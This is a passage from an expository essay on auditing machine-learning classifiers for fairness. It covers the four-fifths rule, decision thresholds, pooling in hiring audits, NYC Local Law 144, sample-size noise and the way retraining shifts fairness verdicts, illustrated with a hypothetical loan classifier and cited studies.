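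They advise using the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to, and reporting both if one uses the difference. When they asked the researchers behind five papers why they had used the difference, all five said that earlier papers had used it. Reporting both is sensible, but the preference for ratios is less convincing, because a ratio of 0.5 could mean one extra mistake in a hundred cases or one in a million.

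### The decision threshold

A lender or employer can also change the verdict without changing anyone's score, by moving the decision threshold. Raghavan and Kim point out that if scores are distributed differently in two groups, the ratio of their selection rates depends on that threshold.

Suppose the scores of creditworthy applicants follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, and group B's curve is slightly lower, by just enough to give the present approval rates of 0.80 and 0.71. Moving the decision threshold then has these effects on creditworthy applicants:

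| Threshold | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Difference | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Present | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The classifier's scores are the same in every row. Under a four-fifths cut-off for approval rates, the classifier passes at the two lower thresholds and fails at the two higher ones, and the reverse is true for refusal rates. With a cut-off of 0.1 for the difference between the groups' rates, it fails only at the strict threshold.

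*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports a more extreme pattern in face recognition. The model scores how alike two photographs are and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rose, the gap between groups' false positive rates approached zero, while the gap between their miss rates approached one. At a high threshold the model declares few matches, so false positive rates are low in every group and can't differ much.

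This study is weak evidence, however. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names rather than by a demographic trait. Alsayed also proposes an index of disagreement between measures, where zero means perfect agreement, and reports values of 1.00 to 1.14 for this model. But in the study's table of four groups, accuracy, false positive rate and miss rate all put the groups in the same order from best to worst. The index for that table is still about 0.91 if one ranks every measure from lowest to highest, because that puts the best group last on accuracy but first on the error rates. Reversing the scale for accuracy lowers the index to about 0.02. The table also gives one group an accuracy of 0.90 with error rates of 0.05 and 0.03, which is impossible because those error rates imply an accuracy of at least 0.95.

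### One pool or many positions

An auditor of a hiring tool has to decide whether to pool the jobs the tool screens applicants for. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can matter. They obtained records from the company pymetrics of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model scores the results, and pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5.

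Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the tool passes. The company's researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if it met both of these conditions:

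- the group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group
- the gap was statistically significant, with z at least 1.96 in the pooled test for two proportions

The analysis included only positions for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and its main results use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many positions. By this test, 10.62% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions drew 25.87% of all applications from Black people. The figures for Asian applicants were 5.32% and 14.74%. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact would have been 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. The test is also stricter than the usual form of the 1978 rule, under which a low ratio was generally enough to count as adverse impact.

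Pooling hides such gaps when they point in different directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The same could happen with the loan classifier. Suppose half of each group wants a car loan and the other half wants a mortgage. The lender approves 60% of group A's car loans and 70% of group B's, but 40% of group A's mortgages and only 26% of group B's. The overall approval rates are still 0.50 and 0.48. For mortgages alone, the impact ratio is 0.65 and z is about 2.6, so the lender would fail both parts of the test.

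Pooling can also create a gap that no single category has. If a lender approved 60% of car loans and 40% of mortgages in both groups, but 90% of group A applied for car loans and 90% of group B applied for mortgages, the pooled impact ratio would be 0.72.

For hiring, Bommasani and colleagues have the stronger argument. People apply for particular jobs, and the 1978 guidelines concern selection for particular jobs. Pooling within broad occupations also hid most of the problem, as only architecture and engineering had impact ratios below 0.8. But analysing positions separately leaves fewer applicants in each analysis, so some real gaps will go undetected.

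The study has other limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the data come from one vendor. The researchers also could not tell which rejected applicants would have done the job well, or how employers used the recommendations. Adverse impact in this sense is a reason to investigate, but the Stanford summary says that the system "discriminated". The summary also gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, when it is the share of their applications. Of Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one such position.

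An auditor must also choose between testing the tool and testing the whole hiring process around it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, takes this distinction from earlier research. Raghavan and Kim note that a screening tool can pass a fairness test at its own decision threshold while ranking one group lower. If employers then interview from the top of the list, the disparity appears at a later stage that the auditor did not test.

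### What the ratio leaves out of the law

Some auditors use the four-fifths rule because they think the law requires it. Watkins and Chen call this "epistemic trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack competence. An impact ratio covers part of one step in a disparate impact case. The plaintiff has to choose a relevant comparison population, show a disparity with a suitable statistical test, and link it to a particular practice. The defendant can then argue that the practice is a business necessity, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

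Several of the steps require judgement. For example, an auditor of firefighter hiring in Brooklyn could compare the firefighters with the population of either Brooklyn or the whole city. Even respectable statistical tests can give conflicting results. In a 2016 case in San Francisco that Watkins and Chen cite, one expert found no significant disparity using Fisher's exact test, while another found a significant disparity using a chi-squared test.

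Watkins and Chen also describe how the rule's meaning changed as computer scientists turned it into a formula. The agencies "generally" regarded a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact, whereas the formula defines disparate impact as a low ratio. The guidelines compare each group with the group with the highest selection rate, but the formula compares a minority with the majority. If an employer hires 40% of the majority, 50% of one minority and 36% of another, the last group's ratio is 0.90 against the majority and 0.72 against the group with the highest rate.

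Of the seven software tools that Watkins and Chen examined, all but Fairlearn included a suggested threshold of 80%. Aequitas also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates. (The loan classifier's false positive rates give a ratio of exactly 1.25.) Leaving the threshold out of a tool does not stop people from using it. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took four-fifths from IBM's toolkit. They admit that it is hard to show how much the original formula contributed to the threshold's spread through these tools, and they have no data on whether anyone was harmed.

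Raghavan and Kim reach a similar conclusion from court decisions. A ratio below four-fifths can be enough for a prima facie case, meaning enough initial evidence to require the employer to defend its practice, but courts have sometimes required more, especially when samples were small. An employer with a ratio above four-fifths can still be found to have discriminated unlawfully. The federal government's recent turn against disparate-impact liability does not give the ratio any more authority.

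They also object, on non-legal grounds, that a model that selects people at random passes any test of selection rates, although it is useless for finding good employees. But selection rates have an advantage over error rates, because they do not depend on records of who turned out to be a good employee. If managers have unfairly given women low ratings, an auditor who treats those ratings as the truth may miss the bias.

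Raghavan and Kim therefore want auditors to combine selection rates with measures of accuracy, such as whether a given score predicts the same performance in each group. Developers can calculate these measures before release because their training data include outcomes. Regulators usually can't calculate them after release, because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed.

### An audit law without a pass mark

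New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios but does not say which ratios are acceptable. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit must also cover combinations of sex and race, which the 1978 guidelines did not require.

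Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require any specific action based on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although that might break other laws against discrimination. DCWP has not set a standard for statistical significance either.

Employers and auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing the data. They can combine records from several employers that hired for different kinds of jobs, as long as the employer relying on the audit contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. They can limit the data to one period or region, though the audit should explain why, and they can leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not distinguish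 pooled from position-level ratios, and that its worked example seems to merge everything. An audit that pooled the pymetrics data would report 0.90 for Black applicants and would not show the problem in individual positions.

Publication still has some value. The summary must give the number of applicants and the selection rate in each category, so a reader can calculate a standard error and apply any cut-off to the ratio. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* that the results could expose employers to discrimination lawsuits. But this matters only if employers publish, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

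### Picking the measure that passes

There are so many choices that an interested party can often find a combination that gives the verdict it wants. The lender could report that its classifier has an impact ratio of 0.96, which is above the four-fifths cut-off. A critic could report that the classifier is 45% more likely to refuse a creditworthy applicant from group B than one from group A. Both statements are true, and a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell how many other measures its author tried.

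The choice of test data also leaves room for manipulation. Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm can raise a group's selection rate by adding qualified members of that group to the data. If the lender doubled the number of creditworthy applicants from group B and still approved 71% of them, the group's selection rate would rise from 0.48 to 0.56 with no change to the classifier. The true positive rate is harder to manipulate this way because it would stay at 0.71, but the lender could raise it by adding creditworthy people with unusually strong applications.

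A regulator could try to prevent this by supplying the test data itself. Raghavan and Kim think this would often be too expensive, because the data must contain exactly the inputs that each model uses. To test a model that scores recorded interviews, for instance, the regulator would need recorded interviews. Sometimes it is also unclear which people to include in the comparison. If software searches a website for the ten best candidates for a job, nobody has applied, so the auditor could compare those ten with everyone on the site, with people in the same industry, or only with people who have the right qualifications.

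### Can anyone be held to account?

Supporters of a cut-off reply that without one, nobody can fail. Local Law 144 is a good example, because an employer can meet its requirements with any impact ratio. Courts weigh several kinds of evidence without a fixed number, but slowly and only when somebody sues. A regulator responsible for thousands of classifiers could not give each one that much attention.

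They can also reply that a regulator could fix the measure in advance along with the cut-off. For example, it could require every lender to report the difference in refusal rates among creditworthy applicants for each type of loan, using all applications from the past year and the decision threshold actually in use. It would also have to specify how to estimate which refused applicants were creditworthy. These rules would leave lenders much less room to choose a flattering number. Bommasani and colleagues make a recommendation of this kind when they ask regulators to measure adverse impact position by position.

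Algorithms make such rules easier to enforce in one respect. Kim and Eisler (2026) observe in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that an algorithm's outputs can be reproduced and its biases measured under controlled conditions, whereas the source of a disparity in a human gatekeeper's "holistic judgment" is nearly impossible to isolate. A regulator with access to the model could rerun it on the same applicants to check the lender's figures or calculate a measure the lender left out.

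Fixing the measure in advance is a good way to prevent selective reporting, but the regulator may still choose the wrong measure. It also gives lenders a target, and Watkins and Chen worry that firms will meet a ratio cheaply instead of spending more to find and reduce discrimination. Using several measures would make this harder, but it could be impossible for a classifier to pass them all, as in the example where equal error rates led to an impact ratio of 0.76. A regulator could instead investigate when a classifier fails any of a few named measures, much as the 1978 agencies used the four-fifths rule.

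The case against a single number is a persuasive warning about choosing measures, but it is not a good reason to do without cut-offs. A regulator who cares most about creditworthy people being refused loans has reason to compare the loan classifier's refusal rates of 0.20 and 0.29 and give little weight to its impact ratio. That regulator still has to decide how large a gap is too large, and whether 100 creditworthy applicants from group B are enough to judge the gap.

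## How much the sample size moves the verdict

Suppose the loan classifier's true positive rates in the whole population match those in the sample, 0.80 in group A and 0.71 in group B, so the true gap is 0.09. If many auditors each tested the classifier on a new random sample of 500 repayers from group A and 100 from group B, about 42% of them would call it unfair under a cut-off of 0.10, even though the true gap is below the cut-off.

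This figure relies on the normal approximation. Over repeated samples, the observed gap roughly follows a bell curve centred on the true gap, and the standard error is the curve's standard deviation. The chance that the observed gap exceeds the cut-off is therefore

P(unfair) ≈ 1 − Φ((cut-off − true gap) / standard error),

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. Here the cut-off is 0.01 above the true gap, the standard error is 0.049, and 1 − Φ(0.2) is about 0.42. (A gap of more than 0.10 in group B's favour would also fail, but the chance of that is negligible here. The calculation leaves out false positive rates, which give the classifier a second way to fail equalized odds.)

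If p is the chance of "unfair", two independent audits disagree with probability 2p(1 − p):

| Test sample | Repayers in group B | Standard error | Chance of "unfair" | Chance that two audits disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present size | 100 | 0.049 | 42% | 49% |
| Ten times larger | 1,000 | 0.015 | 26% | 38% |
| A hundred times larger | 10,000 | 0.005 | 2% | 4% |

With the current sample of 1,200 people, a second audit is almost as likely to contradict the first as to confirm it. Even with 12,000 people, a quarter of auditors would reach the wrong verdict.

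The verdict is this unstable because the true gap is so close to the cut-off of 0.10. If the true gap were exactly 0.10, the classifier would fail in about half of all samples, however large they were. If the cut-off were 0.05 instead, the classifier would correctly fail in 79% of samples of the present size, and would pass in only about one in 200 samples ten times as large.

### False alarms in small groups

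A false alarm is easiest to recognise when the classifier treats both groups identically. Suppose both true positive rates are 0.80 and group A has 500 repayers. The chance that the observed gap exceeds the cut-off in either direction is then 2(1 − Φ(cut-off / standard error)), which depends heavily on the number of repayers in group B:

| Repayers in group B | False alarms at a cut-off of 0.05 | False alarms at a cut-off of 0.10 |
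|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 27% |
| 50 | 40% | 9% |
| 100 | 25% | 2% |
| 200 | 14% | 0.3% |

Enlarging the dataset hardly lowers the false-alarm rate unless it adds actual positives to the smallest group. If group A had 50,000 repayers instead of 500 and group B still had 20, the audit would cover more than 100,000 people, but the false-alarm rate at a cut-off of 0.10 would fall only from 27% to 26%.

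The normal approximation is less reliable when counts are low. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) follows a common rule that requires at least five expected cases of each kind. Twenty repayers with an approval rate of 0.80 give only four expected refusals, so the first row of the table falls just short. An exact binomial calculation also gives about 27% at a cut-off of 0.10.

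When counts are low, the false-alarm rate can also change sharply with the wording of the cut-off or the addition of one person. With 20 repayers, group B's rate can only move in steps of 0.05. If group A's rate is known to be exactly 0.80, failing gaps of more than 0.10 gives a false-alarm rate of 16%, while failing gaps of 0.10 or more gives 40%. Under the "more than 0.10" rule, the false-alarm rate is 25% with 19 repayers, 16% with 20 and 29% with 21, so one more repayer can make the audit less reliable.

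Briscoe and colleagues attribute these jumps to the small number of possible results. A group of five people can produce only 56 different tables of correct and incorrect predictions, while a group of 150 can produce more than 585,000. In six of the 56 tables, the group has no actual positives, so its true positive rate is undefined. Software that records this rate as zero would report a large gap even though the data needed to measure it is missing.

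### Errors of the four-fifths rule

Statisticians noticed the problem almost as soon as US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated how often the rule would be wrong for two and three groups over a range of passing rates. In many situations, procedures that treated all groups alike failed a substantial fraction of the time, and many real disparities passed. For up to ten groups with the same true passing rate, Greenberg also calculated how many applicants each group would need for the lowest observed rate to be, on average, at least four-fifths of the highest.

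Because the rule uses a ratio, its errors depend on the selection rate as well as on the number of applicants. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each and the same true selection rate. By the normal approximation, the rule gives a false alarm about 11% of the time if that rate is 50%, just over 40% of the time if it is 20%, and nearly 60% of the time if it is 10%. With 1,000 applicants per group and a 10% selection rate, it still gives a false alarm about 10% of the time. The rule also misses real disparities. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, about a fifth of samples with 100 applicants per group will pass.

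Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, but the smaller firm hired only three men and two women, so the agencies' one-person check would protect it. If every applicant at both firms had the same 25% chance of being hired, the larger firm would fail the four-fifths rule about 36% of the time and the smaller one about 78%, because the smaller firm rarely passes unless it hires equal numbers of men and women.

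Employers often select applicants in more than one stage. Roth, Bobko and Switzer simulated two-stage hiring in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (2006), with pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants. In their first set of simulations, majority and minority applicants had identical score distributions, so every violation of the rule was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and selection rates of 10% or 30%, the employer violated the rule between 10% and 35% of the time.

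A pool of that kind contains only 24 minority applicants. A simpler one-stage case, in which the employer hires exactly 20 of the 200 applicants, shows why the rate is so high. The employer fails if it hires at most one of the 24, and chance alone produces that result about 27% of the time. Boardman (1979) also assumed a fixed number of hires to calculate both kinds of error exactly in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*.

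In a second set of simulations, Roth and colleagues gave the groups score differences typical of real selection tests. An employer that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview would fail the rule about 75% of the time, so the rule does respond to real differences in scores. But if 35% of employers without any such difference also fail, a failure is only about twice as likely with the difference as without it. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a poor basis for a final verdict.

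### Why absolute gaps come out too large

Chance affects more than the scatter of observed gaps. It also raises their average when the auditor ignores the sign. If both groups have a true positive rate of 0.80, group B's observed rate will be too high in some samples and too low in others, and the signed gaps will average zero. Taking absolute values turns a gap of −0.04 into 0.04, so the positive and negative errors no longer cancel. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is

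√(2/π) × standard error ≈ 0.80 × standard error.

When the true gap is zero and group A has 500 repayers, the measured absolute gap still averages about 0.035 if group B has 100 repayers and 0.07 if it has 20. The average measured gap exceeds the true gap most when the true gap is small. For the loan classifier, with a true gap of 0.09, the measured gap would average about 0.091 in samples of the present size.

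Comparing the highest rate with the lowest makes this worse, because each extra group adds another chance of an unusually high or low result. If ten groups each have 100 repayers and a true rate of 0.80, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates will average about 0.12. A classifier with no true gap between groups would usually fail a cut-off of 0.10.

Lum and colleagues tested six summary measures of this sort on 5,000 simulated people divided into 5 to 150 groups. For all six, the excess grew as the groups became smaller. This can mislead an auditor who compares two characteristics. A model that is equally uneven by age and by language will look worse by language if the data contain 15 age groups and 40 languages. A developer might then give up accuracy to correct a disparity that is mostly noise.

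They propose measuring disparity by the variance of the rates across groups, because the excess then has a simple formula:

average observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

The auditor estimates each group's standard error, averages the squared standard errors and subtracts that average from the observed variance. If the difference is negative, the auditor reports zero.

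With only two groups, the correction amounts to squaring the observed gap, subtracting its squared standard error and taking the square root. For the loan classifier this is √(0.0081 − 0.0024), or about 0.076. If group B had only 20 repayers and the classifier approved 14 of them, the observed gap would be 0.10, but its squared standard error would be larger than the squared gap. The corrected value would then be zero, which means only that the observed gap is no larger than chance would typically produce.

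A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance requires a second correction, because each bootstrap sample contains the chance variation of the original sample plus more from the resampling. The amount to subtract is therefore about twice as large, and Lum and colleagues call the result the "double-corrected" estimator.

One test of the corrections used 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true rate of 0.80, so the true variance was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95% intervals for the variance never contained zero with no correction or with one, but contained it 99.7% of the time with two. When the true rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time with no correction, 68% with one and 95% with two.

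The choice also mattered on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The test set had about 14,650 people, but only about 130 were in the smallest racial group and 15 in the smallest age group, and true positive rates are calculated only from the high earners in each group. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity in true positive rates by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both, so the data could not rule out equal rates.

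Briscoe and colleagues offer a different remedy, which they call cross-prior smoothing. The auditor adds imaginary cases to the small group, usually between five and 20, and divides them among correct and incorrect predictions in the same proportions as in the rest of the data. To test this, they drew a million samples of each size from five to 150 from groups in the COMPAS data and US census income data. On average, smoothing brought the estimates closer to the full group's value for every measure they tested.

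Smoothing can distort a fairness audit, however, because it assumes that the small group resembles everyone else, which is what the audit is supposed to check. Suppose group B had only 20 members, ten of them repayers, and the classifier approved seven of the ten. The observed gap from group A's 0.80 would be 0.10. Adding 20 imaginary cases in group A's proportions would add eight approved repayers and two refused ones. Group B's rate would become 15 out of 20, or 0.75, and the gap would halve to 0.05. If the true gap is zero, the smoothed estimate is more accurate, but if the true gap is 0.10, the smoothed estimate is only half of it.

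Briscoe and colleagues report that the distortion from small samples is significant below about 50 cases and negligible at around 100. That does not make 100 a safe size for a verdict, because a group of 100 people may contain only 50 repayers, and the false-alarm rate at a cut-off of 0.05 is then 40%.

### What happens in real test sets

The test set is usually only a fraction of the data, and dividing it into groups quickly leaves few cases in each. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, used records of 4,652 young people in Catalonia who had taken part in an educational programme after a conviction. Their model predicted who would reoffend within five years. They kept 20% of the records, about 930 people, for testing and compared 41 overlapping groups defined by sex, age, origin and province.

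They had already excluded every group with fewer than 100 people in the test set, but the uncertainty was still so large that they considered reliable statements about fairness "near-impossible". They were measuring the quality of risk scores, not approvals and refusals, but a true positive rate would be no less uncertain. About a third of the young people reoffended, so a group of 100 would have about 34 actual positives. If the true positive rate were near 0.80, its 95% interval would extend about 0.13 in each direction.

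The same researchers also predicted depression from a national health registry, this time with about 160,000 people in the test set and at least 2,000 in every group they analysed. The model's performance differed clearly between groups. The chance that it would rank a random person with a diagnosis above a random person without one was about 0.60 in some groups and 0.75 in others, where guessing would give 0.50. The two datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it fits the calculations above. Petersen and colleagues conclude that having enough people from each group in the test set is at least as important as having enough in the training set.

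Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, came closer to a controlled experiment. From about 400,000 online biographies, they drew 50 samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies). They kept the proportion of men and women in each occupation the same across samples. For each of the 200 samples, they trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on 70% of the biographies to predict each person's occupation from 28 possibilities, and tested it on the other 30%.

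For surgeons, most of the smaller samples showed a lower true positive rate for women than for men, but some showed the opposite. An auditor with one such sample could have reported discrimination against either sex. The results varied because the counts were small. A sample of 10,000 biographies contained 51 female surgeons, so only about 15 were in the test set. The models predicted "surgeon" for an average of 41 people in the smallest test sets, compared with 903 in the largest. The auditor could not have detected this problem from the models' overall accuracy, which was between 0.72 and 0.86.

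Jourdan and colleagues found that the gap in selection rates varied much less than the gap in true positive rates, and they recommend the selection-rate gap for small samples. But selection rates for "surgeon" mostly reflect how many men and women are surgeons, which the sampling held constant, so a stable gap is little help to someone who wants to know whether the model overlooks women who are surgeons. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that what a measure means may rule out replacing it with a steadier one.

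The experiment also can't show how much of the variation came from the test sample, because the training data changed each time as well, and retraining can change the gap even when the test sample stays the same.

### How the rules compare as the sample grows

The same calculation can show how a fixed cut-off of 0.10, the Wald test and a tolerance of 0.10 with a 90% interval would each judge the loan classifier. The table gives the chance of each verdict for three possible true gaps, with group A's true positive rate at 0.80 throughout:

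| True gap | Sample | Cut-off: unfair | Wald test: unfair | Tolerance: fair | Tolerance: undecided | Tolerance: unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present size | 2% | 5% | 48% | 52% | under 1% |
| 0 | Ten times larger | under 1% | 5% | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.09 | Present size | 42% | 45% | 6% | 91% | 3% |
| 0.09 | Ten times larger | 26% | over 99% | 16% | 83% | 1% |
| 0.15 | Present size | 84% | 84% | under 1% | 74% | 25% |
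| 0.15 | Ten times larger | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% | 7% | 93% |

A fixed cut-off works well when the sample is large and the true gap is not close to the cut-off. With ten times the present data, it would almost always give the right answer for true gaps of 0 and 0.15. It is indefensible as a final verdict on a group with 20 actual positives, where more than a quarter of classifiers with no true gap would fail a cut-off of 0.10 and more than half would fail one of 0.05. The calculations, the simulations and the studies of real data all support this.

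At both sample sizes, the significance test wrongly fails about 5% of classifiers whose true gap is zero. At the present size, it gives much the same verdicts as the fixed cut-off. With ten times the data, a classifier with a true gap of 0.09 would nearly always fail the test but would pass the cut-off about three times in four. Supporters of the two rules would still disagree if they had more data, because they differ on whether a gap of 0.09 is acceptable.

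The tolerance rule produces the fewest wrong decisions, but it often produces no decision. If the true gap is 0.15, three-quarters of samples of the current size would leave the lender "undecided", while a fixed cut-off would detect the disparity 84% of the time. People in group B might reasonably prefer the cut-off. But it also raises more false alarms, and a calculation about samples cannot determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each disparity detected.

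Petersen and colleagues would give an expert in the field an interval for each group and leave the judgement to that person, which lends some support to people who reject any single number. The expert would at least see which groups are too small to judge. But looking at several measures does not make any of them less noisy, and with small groups it gives someone with a stake in the verdict more chance results to choose from. A larger sample would not settle which measure matters, either.

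## How much the data split and retraining move the verdict

The intervals calculated so far treat the loan classifier as fixed. But the lender trained it on past loans, and other choices along the way, many of them random, would have produced a different classifier with its own true gap.

If the lender splits the data again and retrains the model, the model may learn from different people's records and be tested on different people. Training can also involve chance even when the data stay the same. A neural network, for instance, starts from random weights (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) and reads the training records in a random order. Both depend on the seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator.

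A confidence interval for a trained classifier accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from which people were in the test sample. Testing more people would shrink the loan classifier's standard error of 0.049, but the lender's next model could still differ from the present one just as much.

### Random splits

Researchers often divide a single dataset at random into training and testing parts. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues believed they were the first to point out how much this split affects fairness measures. They ran ordinary algorithms and several designed to reduce unfairness on five datasets, using ten random splits with two-thirds of the records for training. A single algorithm's impact ratio could vary widely from split to split. On census data, one method offered perhaps the best balance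 between accuracy and fairness to women, but its ratio varied so much that they hesitated to recommend it.

Friedler and colleagues called this "training instability" and advised researchers to report results over a moderate number of splits. But a new split also changes the test records, so their experiment can't show how much of the variation came from training. Their smallest dataset, on the firefighters in the *Ricci* case, has 118 records. A third of that is 39 people, few enough that the ratio could vary a lot between test sets even with the same model.

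*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes two experiments that help separate the effect of the data split from that of retraining. In one, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 records and trained a new classifier on each sample. In the other, they trained one classifier and repeatedly tested it on new samples of 1,000. They found fairness measures highly sensitive to the sample, especially on a dataset of home-equity loans. An auditor who runs both experiments can see how much of the variation would remain if the lender never retrained.

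### Retraining on the same data

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues held even the random seed fixed. They trained image classifiers with 27 techniques, 22 of them meant to reduce bias, and repeated each training run 16 times with the same data, data order and starting weights. The models still differed. Training software splits its sums among many processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Because computers round numbers, the order of addition can slightly change the total, and these differences can grow over millions of steps.

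With one bias-reducing technique, the gap in selection rates between men and women ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points across the 16 runs. Another technique scored 17.9% on a measure of disparate impact in one run and 20.4% in an identical run. Under a 20% limit, apparently the four-fifths rule in another form, only the first of these two models counted as fair.

These are extreme cases. For an ordinary model that labelled objects in photographs, the average gap in selection rates moved by less than 0.1 points, although the gaps for individual labels moved more. Even when two models are tested on the same images, part of any difference between them is due to sampling chance, because they make mistakes on different people.

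In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for the main source of randomness when the seed changes. They trained a small neural network to predict people's incomes from census data, kept the same split throughout, and measured the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They did 50 runs varying both the starting weights and the data order, 50 varying only the weights, and 50 varying only the order. Changing the order alone produced about as much variation in the measure as changing both, while changing the weights alone produced very little.

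The gap also kept changing from one pass through the training data to the next, long after the model's accuracy had settled. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the model's less certain predictions for members of under-represented groups, which the last few batches of records can change. A developer who stopped training one pass earlier might therefore get a different verdict. Someone who can't train the model dozens of times can still get a rough idea of the variation by measuring the gap after each pass of a single run.

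Retraining matters most when the test sample is large. Suppose it moves the loan classifier's true gap around an average of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.03. That is about as much as in the example from Qian and colleagues that ranged over 12.6 points. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the observed gap of a newly trained and newly tested model has a standard deviation of

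√(standard error² + 0.03²).

The last two columns give the chance of an "unfair" verdict at a cut-off of 0.10:

| Test sample | Standard error | Standard deviation with retraining | Present classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present size | 0.049 | 0.057 | 42% | 43% |
| Ten times larger | 0.015 | 0.034 | 26% | 38% |
| A hundred times larger | 0.005 | 0.030 | 2% | 37% |

At the current sample size, retraining barely affects how uncertain the verdict is, because sampling noise is already so large. With a hundred times the data, an auditor could be almost certain that the current classifier would pass, but more than a third of its retrained versions would fail.

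### A hundred models and one defendant

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, isolated the effect of the training records by keeping the training method and its settings fixed. They set aside a test set and drew 101 training sets from the remaining records by bootstrapping. They trained a model on each and used all 101 models to classify the same test people. They repeated this for ten splits of the data.

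To measure how often the models agree about a person, they define "self-consistency" as the chance that two models picked at random give that person the same prediction. If B₀ of the B models predict "negative" and B₁ predict "positive",

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree about a person. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the decision depends on which model the developer happened to train. The formula doesn't use the recorded outcome, which helps when auditors distrust the records, but it also means that the models can score 1 and all be wrong.

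On COMPAS data, with random forests (models that combine many decision trees), about half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For each of them, at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary. This affected racial groups almost equally. In an older census dataset, by contrast, most people scored above 0.9, but the predictions for men were noticeably more arbitrary than those for women. (Bootstrap samples contain only about 63% of the distinct training rows, so these models may disagree somewhat more than models trained on fresh data.)

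Cooper and colleagues propose letting the models vote and giving no prediction when self-consistency is below a chosen level. They mostly used 0.75, which with 101 models means abstaining if 15 or more dissent. In a two-stage version, each voter is itself the majority vote of many models, which raises agreement and leaves fewer people without a prediction. These are some of the gaps they found, in percentage points:

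| Data and measure | Average over single models | Vote with abstention | Two-stage vote with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older census data, miss rate by sex | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, miss rate by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, false positive rate by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

They conclude from these and many similar results that nearly all the standard benchmarks are close to fair once one accounts for this variation. The older census data was one of two exceptions. Individual models often had very different error rates for different groups, but most of those differences averaged out over many models. They had set out to study arbitrariness and did not expect this result. They think it casts doubt on research that tested a handful of models, found a large gap and then presented a method for removing it.

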